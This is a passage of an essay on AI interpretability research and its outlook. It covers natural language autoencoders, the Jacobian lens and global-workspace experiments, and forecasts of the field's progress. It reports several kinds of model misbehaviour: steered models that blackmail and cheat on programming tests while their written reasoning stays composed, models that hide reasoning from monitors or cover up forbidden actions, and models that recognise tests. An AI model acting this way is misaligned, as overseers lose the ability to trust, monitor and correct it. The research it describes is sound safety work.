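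They also ran an auditing game, a task designed to be hard, in which an automated investigator tries to find out what is wrong with a model. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, investigators with NLAs identified the motivation 12–15% of the time. Those without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

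In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. An occasional false explanation would have done little harm, because the explanations only had to suggest where to look and the researchers could then check the data directly.

### Testing for invented details

NLA explanations sometimes contain false details. In one example from Anthropic, an explanation included a reference to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Researchers can catch such errors by comparing each claim with the text, but they can't check claims about the model's unwritten reasoning this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across explanations and give little weight to single claims.

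The training objective does little to discourage invented details. A false detail isn't penalized if the reconstructor ignores it, and it may even improve the reconstruction. For example, if the real text is a first-person description of clothes, an invented jacket could bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation. An explanation can therefore identify an activation without explaining it, a distinction that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title.

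Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measure three things separately: how much information someone can recover from an explanation, whether the context supports its claims, and how well it is written. They also argue that rewarding a single best guess at the activation ignores some of what an explanation conveys. Suppose an activation is one number and the score is squared error. One explanation leaves two equally likely values, −1 and 1. Another leaves every value between −1.73 and 1.73 equally likely. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both explanations earn the same reward even though the first narrows the possibilities to two.

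Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation and rewards the verbalizer accordingly. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of invented claims and bad writing. That growth suggests that ordinary NLA training makes explanations more informative but less reliable in some ways.

In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge a model had not expressed, show whether a hint had misled it, and detect when it made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but long training could lower some of them. Training for the best reconstruction might therefore produce a worse auditing tool. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims NLAs made and let them use activations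 from several layers and tokens at once.

Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript also takes an impractical amount of compute, because the NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes.

### Steering emotion concepts

An accurate description of an activation does not show whether the model uses the information the activation represents. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested this for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its activations on them, and used the averages to get a direction for each emotion. They then added these directions to the residual stream while the model worked on other tasks.

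In a version of the blackmail test, adding the direction for desperation increased blackmail, while adding the one for calm reduced it. Adding the desperation direction also increased cheating on programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. In some of these cases the written reasoning remained composed, so the text showed no sign of the cause.

Desperation and calm had opposite effects, which general damage from the intervention would not easily explain. The changes in behaviour were much larger than those Khan and colleagues found in small Qwen models, although that study looked only at sentiment classification. Steering shows that the directions can change what Claude does, but not how much they normally contribute or whether Claude feels anything. The blackmail experiments also used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely behaves this way.

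### The Jacobian lens

Sofroniew and colleagues had to choose their list of emotions in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead searches an activation for every word in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Sonnet 4.5.

The J-lens improves on an older method called the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The logit lens works well near the end of a model but poorly in earlier layers, where the same information may lie along different directions. The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers would do to the activation.

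A small change to the stream at layer ℓ and token t alters the final layer's stream at that token and every later one. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for how much each number in the final stream changes per unit of change in each number at layer ℓ. The researchers average it over starting tokens t, over the same or later tokens t′, and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

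This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by that matrix and apply the model's normal last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm rescales the list as the model does. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring tokens.

The averaging matters because a representation has different effects in different contexts. A direction for spiders might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a story. Across many texts, it may most consistently make "spider" itself more likely. The lens therefore finds words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, even if it is about to produce a different one.

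When Claude was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

A reading takes little more than a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so it needs far less compute than an NLA explanation. It is also much cruder, because it lists single tokens without describing how they relate. A concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own in the basic version.

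### Evidence for a small workspace

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to argue that language models have something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain does most of its processing in specialised parts outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the processing that adjusts their posture.

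Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens direction in every layer. At any moment, about 25 of these directions were active above chance in the middle layers, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. Their main claim is that this small part of the activations contains the information a model can report and use flexibly in reasoning.

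To test it, they swapped the amounts of two J-lens directions in the stream. If the amount of "spider" is 5 and that of "ant" is 0.2, the swap makes them 0.2 and 5 and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. On the prompt about webs, this changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

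Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, so Claude evidently used the step to work out the answer. If swapping the step had worked only because the "ant" direction already contains some of the number 6, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also needed to show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. Without using the lens, they built a direction for each middle step by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They then split it into its J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. They did the same for questions that ask Claude to think of something and report it, using concept directions with only 6–7% of their variance in the J-space. The table shows how often swapping each part worked. A swap counted as successful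 if the new word was among the model's five most likely outputs for reports, or if the new answer was the most likely output for two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept direction | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else in the concept direction | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

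The naming result is partly built into the method, because the researchers identified J-lens directions by their effect on the words a model produces. The two-step result is more informative, since Claude never says the middle step. The last row suggests that even the remainder's small effect comes mostly from changing the J-space in later layers.

Another experiment tested whether many processes can use the same representation. For example, the researchers replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, these swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst, so the evidence for a general-purpose representation is clearer for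 some concepts than for others. Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may not capture how it represents them.

### Tasks that bypass the workspace

The theory also predicts that routine processing should not need the workspace. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the J-lens directions for Spanish and French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

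They found a similar split for line breaks, which Haiku places by tracking a character count along a curve. While Sonnet continued a passage and broke its lines in roughly the right place, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When they instead asked Sonnet for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Sonnet seems to bring the count into the workspace only when a question requires it.

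To see what depends on the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept any direction for a word the model was likely to say next, so that the removal would not just block the answer. Removing directions across the widest range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. It barely affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions, but made translation and sonnet writing much worse. Performance on maths problems fell less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because it could then reread the intermediate results instead of holding them in its activations.

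An experiment that did not use the lens also supports the workspace's boundaries. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names in different proportions and put the result in an ordinary sentence. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Lens readings become meaningful at about the same depth, so the boundary is less likely to be an artefact of the lens.

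The comparison with the brain is looser than the name suggests. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clearly separate specialised processors, and that information in a transformer passes forward through the layers instead of circulating in loops. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Before publication, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey discussed the work with Lionel Naccache and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading developer of the brain theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

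### A cleaner average

The J-lens gives every starting token equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters of similar ones, calculates a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these with learned weights:

J_ℓ = Σ_k w_k J_ℓ,k

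In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also traces effects back through the layers differently, using a method from another variant called the R-lens, and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. It still uses one matrix per layer, so researchers can substitute it directly for the original. In the team's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented it as preliminary work but released the code and lenses for others to check.

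### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its original programme, which aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

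One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors will need to read activations if more of the reasoning takes place only there.

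Another reason is that models have already misbehaved in serious ways. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model represented when it acted and which parts of its context led to the decision. The team has recently worked hard on such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

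The team behind the toy models, the largest early feature dictionaries and circuit tracing no longer treats full understanding as its main task. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models reason and how they generalise from training. Lindsey's reasons for the change concern what safety work needs now, so the change is not in itself evidence that full understanding is impossible.

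### A different question from circuits

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) examines what the workspace paper adds to Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had already traced hidden reasoning steps, planned rhymes and concepts shared between languages. Gurnee and colleagues repeated versions of all three results using the same kind of test, replacing one internal concept with another and checking whether the answer changed to match. But the lens produces these results without training a dictionary of millions of features or building a graph for each prompt. The experiments on routine tasks also go beyond the earlier work by showing that a model can represent something in a readable form without using it.

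But most of these methods serve a different purpose from circuit tracing. On the prompt about webs, the lens shows that Claude represents a spider, and the swap shows that this affects the answer. Neither shows how the words "spins webs" led to "spider", or how the model got from "spider" to 8. An attribution graph is meant to show both steps, though error terms and missing attention often leave gaps. NLAs show even less of the mechanism, since each explanation describes one activation at one token.

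In the line-breaking example, the J-lens would show no sign of the count that determines where Claude breaks its lines, although feature dictionaries had revealed it. If training made some harmful behaviour equally routine, the lens might miss that too, whereas a method that traces computation would have a chance of finding it.

Some researchers are also trying to describe a model's computation in words. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a natural language transcoder, which would describe what a stack of layers does to the activations that pass through it. The proposal is at an early stage, and such a description could predict the layers' output but be wrong about how they compute it, as Olah's toy transcoder was.

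## Which advances changed what could be asked, and can the trend be extrapolated?

People who expect interpretability to succeed often cite its successes since 2020. How well those successes predict progress over the next few years depends partly on what kind they were. The table shows whether each of the main results was a qualitative advance, meaning that it answered a kind of question earlier tools could not answer at any budget.

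| Date | Model studied | Question it could answer | What stayed unexplained | New kind of question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | InceptionV1, an image classifier | Which weights make a neuron respond as it does? | Neurons with several meanings | Yes |
| 2021 | Transformers with one or two layers | Why does a head attend to this token? | MLP layers | Yes |
| 2022 | Toy networks | When does a network store more features than it has dimensions? | Whether large models do so | Yes |
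| 2022 | GPT-2 small | Which heads produce a whole behaviour, and by what routes? | MLP layers, other behaviours | Partly |
| October 2023 | One-layer transformer | What does the model represent that nobody thought to look for? | How features interact, how many there are | Yes |
| 2024 | Small open models | Which features act on which others? | Why heads attend, large models | Yes |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | What does a commercial model represent? | Rare concepts, most layers | No |
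| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Which steps led a commercial model to this word? | Attention, whatever the error terms hide | Partly |
| July 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Which features make any given head attend? | Competition between tokens | Partly |
| November 2025 | Sparse transformers trained on code | What is the complete circuit for a task? | Whether ordinary models work this way | Partly |
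| May 2026 | Three Claude models | What does one activation represent, in sentences? | Which claims are true | Doubtful |
| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Which concepts can the model report and reason with? | How it computes them | Yes, narrowly |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Can ordinary neurons serve as the units? | Weak activations, unusual text | No |

The 34-million-feature dictionary of May 2024 was the largest jump in scale, but it did not change what researchers could ask. Anthropic used much the same kind of sparse autoencoder as in October 2023, and a laboratory with enough money could have trained the larger one then. Researchers could now look for features for deception and power-seeking, which the earlier one-layer model lacked, because they were studying a different model. They were still asking what a network represents, as they had with 512 neurons seven months earlier.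 The study did show that the method works on a commercial model, which nobody had known and which matters a lot for forecasting.

Circuit tracing is harder to classify. In 2024, researchers built transcoders and automatically found circuits made of features. With an unlimited budget, they could have trained dictionaries for every layer of a commercial model, removed the features one at a time, and found Texas as the intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. So the new kind of question dates from 2024, and the work of March 2025 made it practical to ask about a model that people use.

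Natural language autoencoders give a new kind of answer because their sentences can express how concepts relate to each other, which a list of features can't. But nobody can yet tell which claims in those sentences are true, so the answers settle very little. The Jacobian lens has a stronger claim to having changed what researchers could ask. They could already swap one concept for another, but the lens gave them the first way to separate the part of a representation that Claude can report and reason with from the rest.

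The claim that neurons are readable fails the test because researchers were already reading neurons in 2020. The test identifies only advances that let researchers ask new questions, so it misses those that make old questions easier to answer or the answers more trustworthy. The claim may still matter more for tractability than some of the results that pass, since it would spare researchers the work of training a dictionary and the errors a dictionary introduces.

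Six results in seven years changed what researchers could ask. That is too few to fit a trend to, and several of the judgments about which results qualify are open to dispute. The count also can't be used to predict which question will become answerable next. Since at least 2022, researchers have wanted to establish that a model contains nothing that would make it deceive its users, and none of the six results lets them do so.

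### Five trillion features by March 2025

Dictionary size is easy to count, but its early growth would have been a poor basis for extrapolation. The main dictionary of October 2023 had 4,096 features and the largest of May 2024 had 33,554,432. That is 8,192 times as many in under eight months, or one doubling about every 18 days. At that rate, the largest dictionary would have passed five trillion features by March 2025, whereas the transcoder that Anthropic used for circuit tracing that month had 30 million.

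The estimate also depends on the choice of starting point. The 2023 study trained dictionaries with up to 131,072 features, and growth from that size is only 256-fold. Extrapolating that growth gives roughly 60 billion features for March 2025, which is about a hundredth of the other estimate but still about 2,000 times the actual number.

The feature counts for the three dictionaries also don't measure the same thing. All 34 million features describe a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and most of them were dead. The 30 million features are spread across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and approximate MLP layers. The curve mostly reflects how much compute a company decided to spend on one kind of experiment.

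Nobody knows the total number of features, so the 34 million can't be converted into a reliable percentage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the 34 million at a few per cent. But the studies of 2025 found that dictionaries of different sizes divide up the same activations differently, so there may be no fixed total.

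### What would have to be measured

A useful trend would measure what share of the computation in each year's strongest models researchers can explain at a fixed standard of faithfulness, and how much work that takes. Several measurements come close, but no team appears to have repeated any of them on successive frontier models.

When GPT-4 was run through OpenAI's dictionary, it performed like a model trained with 10% of the compute, but that remains a single figure from 2024. Replacement scores for attribution graphs come from different models with different settings. The finding that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts is one team's judgement of its own work on one model. The success rate in Anthropic's auditing game measures something close to what a safety team wants to know, but it comes from one test on one altered model.

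The closest thing to a series is a set of figures from inneratom-ai, which compare 23 open models by size rather than date. They imply that the number of neurons needed per token grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.66 in Gemma 3 and 0.24 in Granite. If those rates held from 27 billion parameters to a trillion, the larger model would need two to eleven times as many neurons per token, well below the 37-fold growth in parameters. These figures describe how the networks change with size, but don't measure whether researchers are getting better at reading them.

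Progress in AI capabilities is much easier to forecast than progress in interpretability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four capability measures and checks which curve best predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Nobody can run this check on interpretability, because there is no time series of its progress.

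The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that NIST, the US standards agency, could start developing standard metrics and benchmarks for the field, but concedes that this may be premature given the field's current state.

The gap has since come to matter in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until its own ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief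 science officer, sees three drawbacks in using loss for this. But loss is at least a well-defined number that companies can plot, whereas the milestone in understanding has no agreed measure.

### Why some researchers expect success

The best-known forecast is in Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that recent results had made him feel that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He bet that within 5–10 years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, and compared it to an MRI scan. He also stated a goal for Anthropic, to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

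His evidence was the speed of recent change. He said researchers could now trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He acknowledged that researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions.

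Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence and did not predict that interpretability would be ready in time. He wanted companies to put more people on interpretability, and governments to use export controls on chips to gain a year or two. The memo by the Federation of American Scientists attributes the 5–10 year forecast for interpretability to "AI companies", though its only source is Amodei's essay.

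In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho gives reasons for optimism that depend less on how fast the field has moved recently. Like Potts, he argues that neural networks should be easier to study than living things. He also argues that methods such as sparse autoencoders need no labels and improve with more compute, and that such methods have repeatedly outperformed alternatives elsewhere in machine learning. Models also seem to organise what they learn in ways people can recognise. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes.

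Ho also guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide were working on interpretability full time. If so, slow progress may partly reflect how few people have tried. He admits that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained.

Cammarata also argues that if neurons are readable as they are, researchers can skip the long effort to design better dictionaries and do ordinary science on the network, with large numbers of AI agents running the experiments that test each explanation. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and says the outlook may be far better than he had feared. His earlier pessimism gives this view some weight.

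### Why others expect failure

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott made the opposite case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that the useful regularities in such systems appear at a higher level than the individual parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, for example, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

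They also argue that a large model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If the explanation captured the model's behaviour, the model itself could presumably have been far smaller. An explanation that leaves things out will tend to omit the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

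This objection seems right about short summaries of a whole model. The network that learned to add supports it, since researchers found a short formula that could replace the network. But most people who want to understand a model have a particular question, and the answer can be short even if the model is complex. Explanations can also account for rare cases, at least in a tiny model. The bracket circuit that OpenAI found in a small sparse transformer predicted the model's mistakes on unusually long lists.

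Hendrycks and Hiscott then list methods that raised hopes but disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT showed a clear pattern on one set of sentences and a different pattern on another. The list also includes the Chinchilla study and sparse autoencoders, and they conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

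That verdict was harsh in May 2025, and later results have weakened it. A month later, OpenAI used a feature dictionary to find the toxic persona behind emergent misalignment, and in 2026 Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to find the training data that made a model answer in the wrong language. The accompanying advice to start from patterns across many neurons and work down has held up better. Much of the work of 2026, including the emotion directions and the Jacobian lens, roughly follows it.

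Cammarata's essay also met resistance. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch, even though he is an optimist about the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. There is no accepted way to calculate such a percentage, so Hilton's figure, like Cammarata's 90% on a bad day, is best read as a strongly held opinion.

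In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a narrower doubt that applies directly to Amodei's goal. He now thinks interpretability has problems as deep as those of judging an AI by what it says. Like many people, he had once concluded that only looking inside an AI could give real assurance, because a deceptive one could say whatever its developers wanted to hear. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

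A clean inspection result means little unless the inspection's detection rate is known to be high. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 models hide a serious problem, and an inspection never raises a false alarm but finds a real problem only 15% of the time. It catches 15 models and clears 985, of which 85 still have the problem. A cleared model then has an 8.6% chance of hiding a problem, compared with 10% before the inspection. If the inspection found 90% of problems, that chance would fall to 1.1%. Finding a problem is informative at either detection rate.

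Nanda thinks the work would still be justified if it helped only with systems short of superintelligence. He also said he could not reason well about what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve, which is what Goodfire is betting on.

### Casper's ten predictions

Forecasts about interpretability rarely include numbers, but Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made one that did on 5 May 2024. About two weeks before Anthropic published its paper on dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, he listed ten things the paper might do and gave each a probability. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list, and Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, scored it on the day the paper came out.

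| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked example of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the dictionary's training data, competitively | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its features better than standard methods do | 20% | No |
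| Show that a model run through its dictionary performs badly on unfamiliar inputs | 20% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Use disturbances to the features in adversarial training | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new bug absent from that training data | 5% | No |
| Make edits that nobody had chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each item it achieved and −p for each it did not, where p was the probability he had assigned to that item. The total is the number achieved minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations and began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work.

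The score only weakly supports that. If the ten outcomes were independent, luck alone would typically move the total by about one point either way. Casper's own probabilities implied a one-in-three chance that the paper would achieve none of the last seven items. He had also noted that two of them, the fine-tuning and the test on unfamiliar inputs, would not really count as interpretability. His forecast was very good, since everything he thought likely happened and nothing else did. The total mostly shows that the paper was about as good as he had predicted.

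Anthropic did everything in the table that required only a well-chosen demonstration, but nothing that required beating another method. Commenters replied that testing whether the method works on a large model was valuable in itself, and that outsiders could run the other experiments but not that one. Casper agreed that the steering experiments were good, but pointed out that Anthropic had not compared them with other ways of changing a model.

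Outsiders ran such comparisons in 2025, for both probing and steering, and sparse autoencoders mostly did worse. A question on the prediction site Manifold about whether at least eight of the ten would happen by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, resolved as no. This is weak evidence, because the person who ran the question presumed that they hadn't happened and left a short time for objections, but nobody seems to have argued for yes.

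### Old obstacles and new ones

The optimists' best historical argument is that researchers have overcome problems that once looked fatal. In July 2024, Chris Olah wrote about "The Next Five Hurdles" and said that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem.

Each advance has usually solved one problem and left others. Sparse autoencoders let researchers get past polysemantic neurons, but introduced reconstruction errors and dictionaries that differ between training runs. Transcoders made it possible to connect features across a layer, though they can reproduce the layer's output through a mechanism the model doesn't use. Freezing attention made attribution graphs simple enough to draw, but it hid why heads attend where they do, which later work has only partly recovered. Researchers have clearly made progress, but this sequence doesn't show that the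 number of remaining obstacles is shrinking, and reconstruction error has been a problem from the beginning.

If Cammarata's essay is right that neurons mostly never had superposition, the field's most cited success solved a problem that its original units of study mostly did not have. That would be good news about neural networks, but it would make the field's record a slightly worse guide to future progress, because researchers would have spent several years working around a problem they had misread.

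Potts points out that neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning were all neglected before they became central to AI, and that number theory seemed useless until modern encryption. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a field outright, but they don't show how likely a field is to succeed, because they leave out the dismissed fields that failed. When Potts imagines his own livelihood depending on assessing a model's risk, he puts his near-term trust in massive adversarial testing of behaviour and treats interpretability as a long-term investment.

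The milestones are also subject to selection, because the teams that produce them choose which examples to publish. Anthropic's researchers said their Haiku cases were successes from a larger pool. Hendrycks and Hiscott select failures instead. The fairest evidence comes from predictions that researchers made before they knew the answer, and that record is mixed. Predictions from a worked-out mechanism have done better than predictions that a tool would prove useful. Google DeepMind's team expected features to beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data and was wrong. Anthropic's team correctly predicted from the line-breaking circuit that inserting "@@" would disrupt Claude's character count, and OpenAI's team correctly predicted the bracket mistakes.

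### Models that change faster than the methods

The models to be explained are also changing, whereas extrapolation assumes they stay roughly the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

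A lower loss means that interpretability results go out of date sooner. A method can carry over to the next model, but a dictionary, a set of labels or a traced circuit generally has to be remade or at least rechecked. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the most detailed circuit studies so far, dates from October 2024. A lower loss does not by itself make a model harder to interpret. It could come from better data or a better training method, and some of Cammarata's evidence suggests that improved architectures can make networks easier to read.

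Kaplan points out that training after pretraining changes models in ways that pretraining loss does not capture. Anthropic has found that its newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. An interpretability tool that was good enough to supplement a readable chain of reasoning in 2025 may have to explain the model's reasoning without one in 2027.

### What AI agents can speed up

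More capable models could also do the interpreting. Goodfire's agents described the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter model, which would have taken people far too long. Rather than trust the agents, the researchers could test the descriptions by putting the activations the descriptions predicted back into the model. Where such a mechanical test exists, agents can propose thousands of explanations and discard the bad ones.

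Adding more agents helps much less when the test itself is the difficulty. A full completeness test of the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small would cover about 67 million subsets of heads, which a large team of agents might manage. A circuit of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰ subsets, too many for any number of agents. Goodfire's search for the most damaging combinations avoids testing every subset, but a search that finds nothing may, like an inspection, have missed something.

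Agents can also make evidence look stronger than it is. When GPT-5 describes the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, it may be recalling a famous paper. An agent that writes a hundred plausible rules for a weight will probably find one that fits by chance, which is why the researchers who tried this retested the rules on new text. It seems reasonable to expect many more explanations from AI agents over the next few years, but whether they will be more reliable depends on tests that people still have to devise.

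Two teams that together produced many of the results in the first table have since changed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced one team's move away from near-complete reverse-engineering in 2025, and Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. These decisions don't prove that full understanding is out of reach, but extending the teams' past progress towards it assumes work that they no longer plan to do. Goodfire and some researchers at OpenAI still pursue the older aim, with different methods and on smaller models or simpler units.

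### The 2027 goal in December 2026

Anthropic has not met Amodei's goal. Amodei did not say which problems count, what share is "most", or whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. If he meant the end, the company has a little over a year left.

Anthropic's own documents suggest it still has some distance to go. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model in all contexts as very unlikely. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, a review of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes to assessments of that kind, but the argument does not depend on being able to find everything inside a model. The report's listed limitations include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that misalignment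 which appears only in certain contexts is harder to find than expected.

The race that Amodei described has also gone the way he feared. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. By late 2026 he wanted capabilities to slow down, in addition to the faster progress in interpretability he had wanted in 2025. He argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists how well developers can look inside a model as one of several things that determine whether they keep control of it, along with careful training and a willingness to hold a model back.

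Anthropic's new priorities may bring Amodei's goal of detecting "most model problems" closer, though not by the route he had in mind. Much of that goal involves catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, which may not require a full account of how the model works. To show success, Anthropic would need to measure the detection rate for its current models on problems that investigators did not know about in advance. The closest published figure is the 12–15% from the auditing game, which used a 2024 model and a task designed to be hard. Amodei's longer-term bet, on a reliable MRI for AI, runs until between 2030 and 2035.
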